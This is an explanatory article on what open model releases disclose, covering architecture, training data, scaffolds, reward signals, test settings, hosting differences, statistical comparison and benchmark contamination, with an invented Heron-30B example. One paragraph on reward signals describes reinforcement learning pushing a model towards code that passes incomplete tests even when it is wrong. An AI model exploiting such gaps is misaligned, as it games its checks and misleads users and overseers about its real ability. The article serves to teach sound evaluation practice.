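# Reporting Standards for AI Model Results: What Open Model Releases Disclose About Architecture, Training Data, Scaffold and Reward Signal

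## What is an open model release, and what does it report?

In an open model release, a developer publishes a trained AI model that other people can download and run on their own computers. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The developer usually also publishes a description of the model and a table of its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) puts the number of new models on Hugging Face, a widely used repository, at roughly one to two thousand a day. Few people can try more than a handful of them, so they rely heavily on the scores to tell models apart.

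### From raw text to a score

To see where such a score comes from, suppose a company called Heron Labs builds a language model with 30 billion parameters and names it Heron-30B.

Heron-30B is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. The architecture is the design of the network, meaning the number of layers, their width and the rules by which information moves through them. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism helps the network draw on the most relevant parts of its input (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Heron Labs chooses the architecture, and training then sets the weights.

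Architecture affects a score by limiting what the model can do in a test. A network can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so a task whose files exceed this limit, called the context window, will not fit. Architecture also determines how much computation each answer requires, and the parameter count alone can be a misleading measure of this. Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion are active for each token. The network selects 16 of 896 small sub-networks for each token and always uses two others. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the card that accompanies the weights, reports these figures.

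Heron Labs next gathers several trillion tokens of web pages, books and computer code, and filters out duplicates and junk. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of this text and predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Many such adjustments produce a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet reliably follow instructions. The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a release from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by a further 1.9 trillion in "mid-training", a stage with longer and more carefully chosen documents.

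A benchmark is meant to measure the knowledge and skill that a model gains from its training data, but the data may also contain the benchmark itself. If a web page in the training data includes the test questions with their answers, Heron-30B can reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. This is called contamination, and it covers close variants of the questions as well as exact copies.

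After pretraining, Heron Labs post-trains the model, starting with supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours those that receive a high reward. For example, Heron-30B writes eight solutions to a programming problem, and a program runs a set of tests on each. Three solutions pass every test and receive a reward of 1, while the other five receive 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token sequences in the three successful solutions more probable and those in the five failures less probable.

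The reward signal is that number, together with whatever computes it. A program that checks the answer is called a verifier, and training with one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Developers use it where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. For other tasks, they may derive the reward from human preferences or from a second model that acts as judge. A reward signal can be elaborate. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the K2 Team trained five specialists, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with knowing when to abstain. Each specialist acted in a simulated setting while a verifier scored the outcome, and the team then merged the specialists' weights into one model.

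Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the verifier accepts, which is correct code if Heron's tests are thorough. If the tests overlook some kind of error, code with that error earns the same reward of 1 as correct code. The reward signal therefore affects every later score, most directly on benchmarks whose scoring rule resembles the training verifier.

Heron Labs now tests the finished model on a benchmark. Stoltz and colleagues describe a benchmark as combining inputs, desired outputs and a method of assessing performance. The method can be very simple: one test of instruction following includes a request for a riddle without punctuation, and a program searches the reply for punctuation marks. Heron Labs chooses a harder benchmark of 500 real software bugs, each with hidden tests that a correct repair must pass.

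A language model on its own turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or run a command. For that, Heron Labs needs a scaffold, the software around the model during a task, which some developers call a harness. The scaffold writes the opening prompt, with the bug report and a list of available tools. When the model's output requests a command, the scaffold runs the command and feeds the result back as new input. It also handles errors, shortens outputs that would overflow the context window, and decides when to stop. Model and scaffold together form an agent. Suppose Heron's scaffold allows 100 steps per bug and the agent repairs 310 of the 500. Each bug gets a single attempt, so the measure is pass@1:

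pass@1 = bugs repaired at the only attempt ÷ bugs in the benchmark = 310 ÷ 500 = 62%

If the limit had been 50 steps, any repair that needed 80 would have counted as a failure, and the score would have been lower with the same model weights.

Heron Labs uploads the weights and reports a score of 62% in a table beside the scores of rival models. This is a first-party result because the developer measured it. If an outside laboratory downloads Heron-30B and runs the same benchmark, the score it gets is a third-party result. The two results can differ even when both parties work honestly.

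### The documents that carry the score

*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes four kinds of document that may accompany a release, including datasheets, model cards and technical reports. A datasheet gives a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. A model card gives a trained model's intended uses, measured performance and known limits. It is short, and on Hugging Face it is the front page of the model's download. A technical report is a longer paper about the same model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, states at the start that it covers the model's "training methods and evaluation results".

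A system card covers a whole product. Researchers at Meta introduced the format in 2022 because a model is often one part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A system card can therefore describe the software around a model, but the developer may run its benchmarks with a different scaffold from the one in the product.

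Documents called model cards can differ widely in what they disclose, even when they come from the same company. NTIA compared the cards for two successive models from Meta. The LLaMA card broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a filtered web crawl called CCNet and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta described the data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA complained that readers cannot tell whether an entry is thin because executives chose to withhold the facts or because of something about the system itself. Gaps in one card can also carry over into another company's card for the same model. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes its own card for Kimi K3, which notes only that Moonshot's card does not disclose the pretraining datasets or collection methods.

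### Where model cards and datasheets came from

Both short formats are older than the models they now describe. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. They wrote questions for each stage of a dataset's life, from the motive for creating it through collection and cleaning to distribution and maintenance, and worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. Their worked examples were a dataset of face photographs and one of film reviews.

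Mitchell, Wu and colleagues did the same for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. They proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They were mainly worried about unequal error rates. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition software failed to detect her face, and developers' documentation did not warn users of such failures. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to report performance separately by age, sex, skin type and similar factors, and by combinations of them. They demonstrated the format on a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling, and found that when it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong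 far more often than for other groups.

That classifier also shows why the template has no field for a scaffold. It takes one photograph and returns one label, with little more than a threshold between the model and the score. Mitchell and colleagues set that threshold at 0.5 and reported it. The nearest thing to a scaffold in their template is a factor called "instrumentation", meaning the camera and its software. Reinforcement learning rewards are missing for a similar reason. People had already labelled the training photographs, and the classifier learned to match the labels using cross-entropy loss, a standard formula that the card names. There was no verifier whose mistakes could teach the model something false. Datasheets have the same limit, since they describe examples that somebody collected, while in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a program grades them.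 The closest question in a datasheet is whether each example has a label.

Both groups called their lists incomplete and invited others to adapt them. A developer could describe a reward signal under the model card's entry for training algorithms, but the template has no separate entry for it, so they could also fill in all nine sections without mentioning it. Mitchell and colleagues warned from the beginning that detail about training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and in their second example, a classifier of toxic comments, they listed the training data as proprietary.

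### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer releases. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access through an app or a paid programming interface (API). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a current example. The term "closed" fits a release better than a company, since OpenAI sells access to closed models and has also published the weights of others.

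An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the strongest. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced it in October 2026 as a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". The post reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The weights followed in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Running the model is harder than downloading it, because its 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each.

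The scores were public for nearly two weeks before the weights were released. During that time, outsiders could send tasks to the model through Moonshot's API, and on launch day Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cited a third-party result. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored the model at 55 on its own index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot had published a launch post rather than a technical report, but overstated the problem a little by writing that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights arrived. With the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the same files again next year, whereas a company can change the model behind an API.

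Another, less flattering third-party result came from Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on users' reactions and command errors in real work sessions. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT Home. This does not contradict Moonshot's table, which measures something different, but the two results give different impressions of the model.

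A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and its training data or the means to rebuild that data. K2-Horizon is one example. For its six models, the K2 Team published 380 intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The pretraining data can be downloaded, and the team released programs that regenerate the data for the later stages. Another example is Apertus 1.5, a Swiss public project. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) also count open "values" as part of full openness, meaning that the principles guiding the model's behaviour are published. A third example is Instella-MoE, whose release includes the evaluation protocols and checkpoints from every major stage (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026).

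Fully open releases are the minority. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, searched for documented base models up to late August 2026 and classed 27 entries as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible. The study normally included only models with a technical report or research paper, so the fully open share of all downloadable models may well be smaller. Xu and colleagues say fully open models still trail open-weight ones in ability, but the K2 Team's own results suggest a narrower gap. Its largest model came first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks against four open-weight models of about the same date, though it lagged in expert-level science.

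When a release is fully open, an outsider with enough determination can reconstruct how a score was produced. Most readers will never do this, and most models aren't open enough to allow it. These readers have only a score, such as Moonshot's 65.7%, and whatever the developer chose to report with it. One reader may want to conclude that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better coding agent than GPT-6 Astra, another that additional reinforcement learning improved on Kimi K3, and a third that the model will handle their own company's code. The same score could support one of these conclusions but be no evidence for another. What does a reader need to know about the model, its training data, its scaffold and its reward signal before the score supports their conclusion?

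## What must be known about the model and the test settings before scores can be compared?

How much a reader needs to know depends on what they want to conclude. One successful repair by any AI system is enough to show that AI can repair a certain bug. To conclude that one model repairs bugs better than another, the reader must know which two models were tested and whether the test conditions were the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts such conclusions by the information each one requires. It was written for scientists who use language models in experiments, but readers of benchmark tables draw the same kinds of conclusions.

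### What closed and open-weight models can show

A company can change a closed model without renaming it, or withdraw it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. They cite an experiment that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them.

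The credit assignment problem is that testers cannot tell whether a closed model's result came from the model itself or from another part of the product, such as a hidden prompt or a filter. For example, Moonshot AI scored Kimi K3 at 42.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 35.0 on SWE-Marathon, a coding benchmark. In a footnote, Moonshot adds that Claude Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, presumably meaning that a different model took over, and that this may have lowered its score. The 35.0 therefore measures Anthropic's service at the time of the test rather than Claude Fable 5 alone.

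Two routes to the same closed model can give different results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a gap in accuracy between models reached through an API and models of the same name in a chat window. One possible cause was that companies send different accounts to different servers. However, tests with three accounts per provider on a set of questions about social bias showed no reliable difference between accounts. Account routing is therefore an unlikely explanation, but hidden prompts and other parts of the product remain possible ones.

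A closed model returns little besides text, which Michaelov and colleagues call the information restriction problem. Some tests depend on the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. In one, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something, and the researcher checks whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Text output shows only the word the model picked. Asking the model how confident it is does not solve this, because its written answer may not match its internal probabilities.

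Michaelov and colleagues combine the three problems into a set of verdicts:

| Conclusion | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: a system did this at least once | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Evaluation: this model performs at this level | Only after solving the versioning problem | Sufficient |
| Comparison: this model outperforms that one | Only after solving versioning and credit assignment | Sufficient |
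| Explanation from behaviour: this feature of the model caused the result | Only after solving all three problems | Sufficient |
| Explanation from the model's internal workings | Insufficient | Sometimes sufficient; may also need training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues allow some exceptions to these strict verdicts on closed models. A mathematical proof from a closed model is as good as any other if someone can check it. A tester can also compare two closed products as products if their versions stay fixed. The comparison won't show why one does better, but a company choosing a coding assistant may not need to know.

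However, they go further and say that researchers should generally not prefer a closed model for its reported performance alone. This seems too strong when outsiders have recently obtained the same score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a December 2025 post from a research group that runs its own tests, notes that developers' scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. A match doesn't guarantee that the model will be the same next year, but it is reasonable evidence for choosing a model today.

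The table may overstate how well open-weight models support conclusions about why a model got its result. In a checklist at the end of their paper, Michaelov and colleagues ask anyone who attributes a result to a design feature to know enough about the model, including its training data, to rule out other causes. For example, someone who claims that extra reinforcement learning made Kimi K3.1 Pro better than Kimi K3 would need to know what else Moonshot changed between the two. Both sets of weights are public, so an outsider can confirm that the newer model scores higher, but cannot identify those other changes from the weights.

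Downloadable weights let a tester run a fixed copy of the model outside any product and read the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Since a developer can replace the files in a repository, the tester should record the download date and the exact revision. The weights do not show what data the model was trained on or how the developer ran its own tests.

### What the files reveal about the architecture

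An open-weight release normally includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a configuration file that lists the network's dimensions. An outsider can work out most of the architecture from these and the weights.

Developers do not always count total or active parameters in the same way. The *K2-Horizon* model named 3.7B has 5.06 billion parameters in total. Its name refers to the "backbone", which excludes the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. A reader comparing models of "about 4B" could therefore match it with a model that is actually smaller. The largest model in that release has 379 billion parameters in total and 376 billion in the backbone, of which 23.6 billion are active per token.

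Before the files are public, readers depend on the developer. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 without its active parameter count, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* noted at the time. The weights and configuration followed ten days after the announcement, and outsiders could then calculate much more than this one number. Of the model's 93 layers, 24 use a form of attention that stores a record of every earlier token, and the other 69 use a design that needs less memory on long inputs. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the memory this growing record takes up. Each of the 24 layers stores 512 numbers per token, at two bytes each:

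24 layers × 512 numbers × 2 bytes × 1,000,000 tokens ≈ 24.6 billion bytes, or 22.9 GiB

That is about a thirteenth of the memory that Llama-3.1-70B, an older model with conventional attention, would need. The attention design can affect scores indirectly, because a host short of memory may shorten the context window.

The configuration also gives the maximum context length, which is 1,048,576 tokens for Kimi K3. It does not show how much of the training used inputs of that length, and only the developer can supply that information. Pretraining for the K2-Horizon models, for instance, used inputs of at most 8,192 tokens, and training on longer inputs began only in mid-training.

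Tokenizers differ enough to distort any figure measured in tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) gives the model's training data as 12.5 trillion tokens, and estimates that the same text would exceed 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it was compared with. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens and splits text into more pieces, so the K2 Team trained it on inputs of 40,000 tokens at a stage where its larger models used 32,000. In a test, a limit of 32,000 tokens likewise allows one model more text than another, and readers can measure the difference only if they have both tokenizers.

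Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Quantization reduces that number, which saves memory and time but rounds the weights more coarsely. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to tolerate four-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onwards, so the four-bit files are the model as its developer intended it. If a host instead compresses a 16-bit model to four bits after training, the rounding may reduce accuracy by an amount the developer never measured. Readers can find the precision of the stored weights in the files, but only the developer can tell them which precision produced the published scores.

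Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, is not in the files at all. A common rule of thumb multiplies the active parameters by the training tokens and then by six. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, supplies both numbers:

6 × 32 billion active parameters × 15.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This estimate covers only pretraining and omits reinforcement learning, failed runs and some of the compute used for attention. Kimi K3's model card does not give the number of training tokens, so readers cannot make even this rough estimate from it. Moonshot credits the new architecture, together with other changes, with about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2. Testing that claim would require knowing the compute used for both models. Readers can rank the two models without this information, but they need it to tell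 whether an improvement came from a better design or from more compute.

Few developers disclose enough about training compute. Only two of the 41 entries in *What Carries Forward?* met its standard. Some reports gave processor hours or a compute budget without explaining the method or the stage of training. A usable disclosure would state the total number of operations, how the developer estimated it, and which training stages it includes.

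### The settings of the test

Two people testing the same model weights can get different scores if they make different choices about how the model picks its words, how long it may write and how many tries it gets.

The temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. In effect, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks them at those rates. At 0.5, the first token's share rises to 94%, and at 0 the software always picks the first. A related setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Moonshot ran all its Kimi K3 tests at temperature 1.0, with top-p at 0.95 for single-step tasks and 1.0 for agents.

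Incorrect sampling settings can distort benchmark scores. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange scores, and the company traced many of them to this problem. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it then enforced the correct temperature and top-p on its own API when the model's thinking mode is on.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter less than it used to, at least on simple benchmarks. Epoch AI looked at four public programs that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and found that they word their instructions differently and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. For agents, the prompt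 is part of the scaffold, which can matter far more. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list scores from 58.0% to 79.8% for one model under different scaffolds.

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a token limit can cut them off before they reach a conclusion. Epoch found that the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss needs a limit above 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond. A setting called reasoning effort also affects how much the model writes. Kimi K3 offers low, high and max, but Moonshot's published scores all come from max, so they don't show how well the model performs for a customer who runs it on low to save money.

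Scores also don't show how much a model costs to run. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis' test suite, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Running the suite with Kimi K3 cost $2,437, 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was also the slowest model in the comparison. The ranking might have been different if every model had received the same token budget. Developers should therefore report both the token limit and the number of tokens used.

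The number of attempts can change a score more than any of these settings. Suppose a model solves a certain task half the time. If it gets four independent attempts and the best one counts, it fails only when all four fail:

1 − (1 − 0.5)⁴ = 1 − 0.0625 = 93.75%

The model would therefore score 93.75% on this task under pass@4, compared with 50% under pass@1. If all four attempts had to succeed, it would score 6.25%.

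The calculation applies to a single task, not directly to a whole benchmark. A model with a pass@1 of 50% might solve half the tasks every time and the other half never, in which case pass@4 is also 50%. If it has an even chance on every task, pass@4 is 93.75%. Any value in between is possible, so a reader cannot convert one measure into the other. Best-of-four scores also depend on having a way to recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with a good test suite may have one, but someone asking for legal advice usually doesn't.

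A score from several runs may be their average, or it may count only the best attempt. Moonshot labels a mathematics result for Kimi K2.6 "avg@32", meaning the average of 32 runs, and the model's card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, states that the coding scores are averages of ten runs. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, without raising it. By contrast, Moonshot labels Kimi K3's scores on ZeroBench, a vision benchmark, "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists such details clearly for each benchmark. For CritPt, a physics test, it lists 40 tasks, five repeats and pass@1.

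The developer must also state how many tasks it ran and how it treated missing ones. Epoch notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of problems with the test infrastructure. A model that solved 334 tasks would score 70.0% if the developer excluded the missing tasks, but 66.8% if it counted them as failures.

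### The same weights on different hosts

Few people own the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so most rent access from a hosting provider. The provider runs the weights with a program called an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that providers advertising the same model may offer different variants and context windows.

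The same model can score very differently depending on which provider hosts it. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics test 32 times on gpt-oss-120b through each of several providers. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports median scores of 93.3% at several hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. A Microsoft employee said that an old version of vLLM had ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request to Azure ran at medium effort when the tester had asked for high. Microsoft fixed the fault, and within days Azure's score was also 93.3%.

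Artificial Analysis now measures such differences regularly. It runs the official weights on its own machines, sends the same questions to each provider, and reports the provider's accuracy as a percentage of its own reference result. The index gives equal weight to tool use, hard academic questions and recall from long documents, with each test repeated 3 to 25 times. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 providers. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference. The others were Novita at 93%, Cerebras at 92%, Groq at 90%, Together AI at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. Amazon Bedrock's 104% may be chance variation.

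When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August, it traced the shortfalls to several causes. Some providers mishandled the model's requests to use tools, and scored 22% on the tool test where the reference scored 37%. Others produced far less reasoning at the same effort setting or cut off long inputs. The shortfall varies by model. Providers of GLM-5.2 ranged from 73% to 100% in later figures, while most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference at launch. These tests may overstate the loss on everyday work, because the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* deliberately favours difficult questions.

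Server failures, such as those caused by overload, can also lower a model's score. In its provider tests, Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the answer wrong. Providers did noticeably worse with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3. Third-party scores are therefore most likely to be wrong in the days after a release, when readers most want them.

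This evidence weakens Michaelov and colleagues' claim that services hosting open-weight models all resolve the versioning problem. Azure's score rose by 13 points although the weights had not changed. A hosted open-weight model is like a closed one in this respect, except that outsiders with enough hardware can run their own reference copy and detect the fault.

Developers can make scores easier to compare. Moonshot publishes a set of checks for providers, and reports that the full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Artificial Analysis publishes nearly everything needed to repeat its own reference runs. Its entry for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lists the weights revision, vLLM version, processors, precision, temperature, top-p and reasoning effort.

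### Differences that chance could produce

Even when all these settings match, a small difference between scores may be luck. Suppose Heron-30B, the invented model that repaired 310 of 500 bugs, scores 62%, and a rival repairs 325 and scores 65%. A different choice of 500 bugs would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be:

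√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 500] ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points

The rival's 3-point lead is therefore about one standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side, from a 3-point lead for Heron to a 9-point lead for the rival, so these results do not establish which model is better.

However, both models attempted the same 500 bugs, and a paired comparison makes use of this. Bugs that both models repaired, or that both failed to repair, say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. Let b be the number of bugs that only the rival repaired and c the number that only Heron-30B repaired. With n bugs in total, the difference is (b − c) ÷ n, and its standard error is:

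√[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

Suppose the rival alone repaired 25 bugs and Heron-30B alone repaired 10. The lead is still 3 points, but the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, so the lead is now about 2.6 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. If the models disagreed on about 232 bugs, as they would if their successes were unrelated, the standard error would be 3.0 points again. Strong models often succeed and fail on the same tasks, so pairing usually lowers the standard error. A reader can do this calculation only if the developers publish results for each task as well as the totals. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck within each task, but they do not make up for a small number of tasks.

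The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of which comparisons Moonshot's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 can support. If the benchmark had 500 tasks and each model had tried each task once, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 0.7-point deficit to Claude Opus 5.5 would be about a quarter of a standard error without pairing, far too little to rank them. Its 7.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would be about two and a half standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The lead could still be due to a more generous token limit or a higher reasoning effort, which the standard error doesn't account for.

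## What must be disclosed about training data to tell ability from memorised answers?

Even when two models run under the same settings on plenty of questions, one of them may have met the questions during training. Suppose Heron-30B takes a test of 500 mathematics questions, and 100 of them were in its training data with their answers. It solves 95% of the leaked questions and 60% of the others:

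(100 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.60) ÷ 500 = 335 ÷ 500 = 67%

A rival model that scores 65% with none of the questions in its training data would rank below Heron-30B, although it is probably better at new questions. Repeating the test would not correct the ranking, because Heron-30B would reproduce the same 100 memorised answers each time.

The 60% on unseen questions is a better estimate of Heron-30B's ability, but it may be too low. If the leaked questions were easy and the model would have solved 80% of them unaided, its score without the leak would have been 64%, and the leak added three points rather than seven. Leaked questions can be easier than the rest. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that easier problems from the programming contest site CodeForces were more likely to have equivalents in a model's training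 data. Readers can correct for this only if they know which questions leaked.

### How benchmark questions get into training data

Many benchmarks are on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where web crawlers copy them. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes two less obvious ways for test material to enter training data. Some benchmarks reuse public text, as the reading test SQuAD does with Wikipedia, so a model may have been trained on the passages but not the questions. Testers also send benchmark questions to companies' APIs, and a company may store them and train on them later.

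A test question can also appear in the training data in different words, for example after a student rewrites a contest problem for a forum or translates it. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. In one of their examples, a benchmark task asks for a function to flatten a nested list, and the training data contains a different function, with different variable names, that does the same job.

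Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, can also bring benchmark material into training. The K2 Team warns in *K2-Horizon* that such text may start from benchmark problems, and that public datasets sometimes include the test questions. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, carries the same risk. If the stronger model has memorised a benchmark, its outputs may reproduce parts of it. The developer could then train on benchmark material without downloading the benchmark, and may have no way to find out what the stronger model was trained on.

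Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers, and developers often take them from the same contests and websites that benchmark authors use. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) cites an audit that traced 1.45 million such problems to twenty original sources. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, word for word in the reinforcement learning data of Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

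A benchmark can influence a model even without entering the training data. Developers often track a benchmark score during training and keep the version that scores highest. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of hidden dependencies between models, found a training configuration for NVIDIA's Nemotron models that used questions from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench in this way. NVIDIA also reported LiveCodeBench-style results as evidence of performance. The highest-scoring version may owe part of its score to luck, so the final score is likely to be a little too high.

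### Leaked answers and practice on the format

Training can give a model the advantage of a student who has seen the exam paper and knows its answers, or that of a student who has worked through many past papers and knows how this kind of exam works. The second advantage also helps with questions the model has not seen.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, using worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half it had seen and to 87.3% on the half it had not. Training on rewritten versions of the questions had almost the same effect. The model had therefore learned something about MuSR puzzles in general, not only the answers to particular ones. On TrueDetective, another benchmark of mystery stories, its accuracy stayed at about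 28%. This is only weak evidence that the skill was narrow, because random guessing would score about 24% and a test this hard might not show a real improvement.

A more realistic experiment mixed 500 rewritten MuSR questions into a training set of 10,000 examples. In each of three models, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the rewritten ones. The dose was chosen to match the estimated rate of duplicates for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The rate is probably lower for other benchmarks, since MBPP consists of basic exercises that appear in any large collection of code. A search of Olmo 3 data found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The result shows that practice on a format can raise a score by this much, but not that it usually does.

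The effect also varied by benchmark. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped or did harm, while training on rewritten MBPP tasks also improved results on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The MBPP training seems to have made the model better at short Python tasks generally, which is what a user would want. Whether practice on a format is a problem therefore depends on what the reader concludes from the score. It should matter little to a company whose work resembles the benchmark, but it matters to someone who takes the score as a sign of general reasoning ability, and leaked answers mislead both.

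### Checks that need the training data

The most common check looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. In K2-Horizon, the K2 Team split each benchmark item into question, answer and any accompanying passage, and indexed every 8-gram in the questions. They then searched every training document for matches, extended each match token by token, scored how much of the item the document contained, and removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher.

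Developers measure the overlap between test questions and training data differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Suppose a question has 40 tokens, and a web page in the training data copies the first 20. The question contains 33 different 8-grams (sequences of eight consecutive tokens), and 13 of them are on the page. Under one common rule, a single shared 8-gram is enough to count the question as contaminated. Other developers calculate the share of 8-grams that match, 13 ÷ 33 or 39%, or the share of tokens that match, 20 ÷ 40 or 50%. Zhang and colleagues found all three methods in use, and the most common n-gram length was 13 tokens.

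This method can flag harmless text, such as a stock phrase that appears in hundreds of law school admission questions. It can also fail for technical reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first version of its tool did not work properly on two reading benchmarks, in one case because the questions are short and refer to a separate passage. The method's main weakness is that it misses paraphrases and translations. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published methods on the semantic duplicates they had found, and no method removed more than 6.5% of them.

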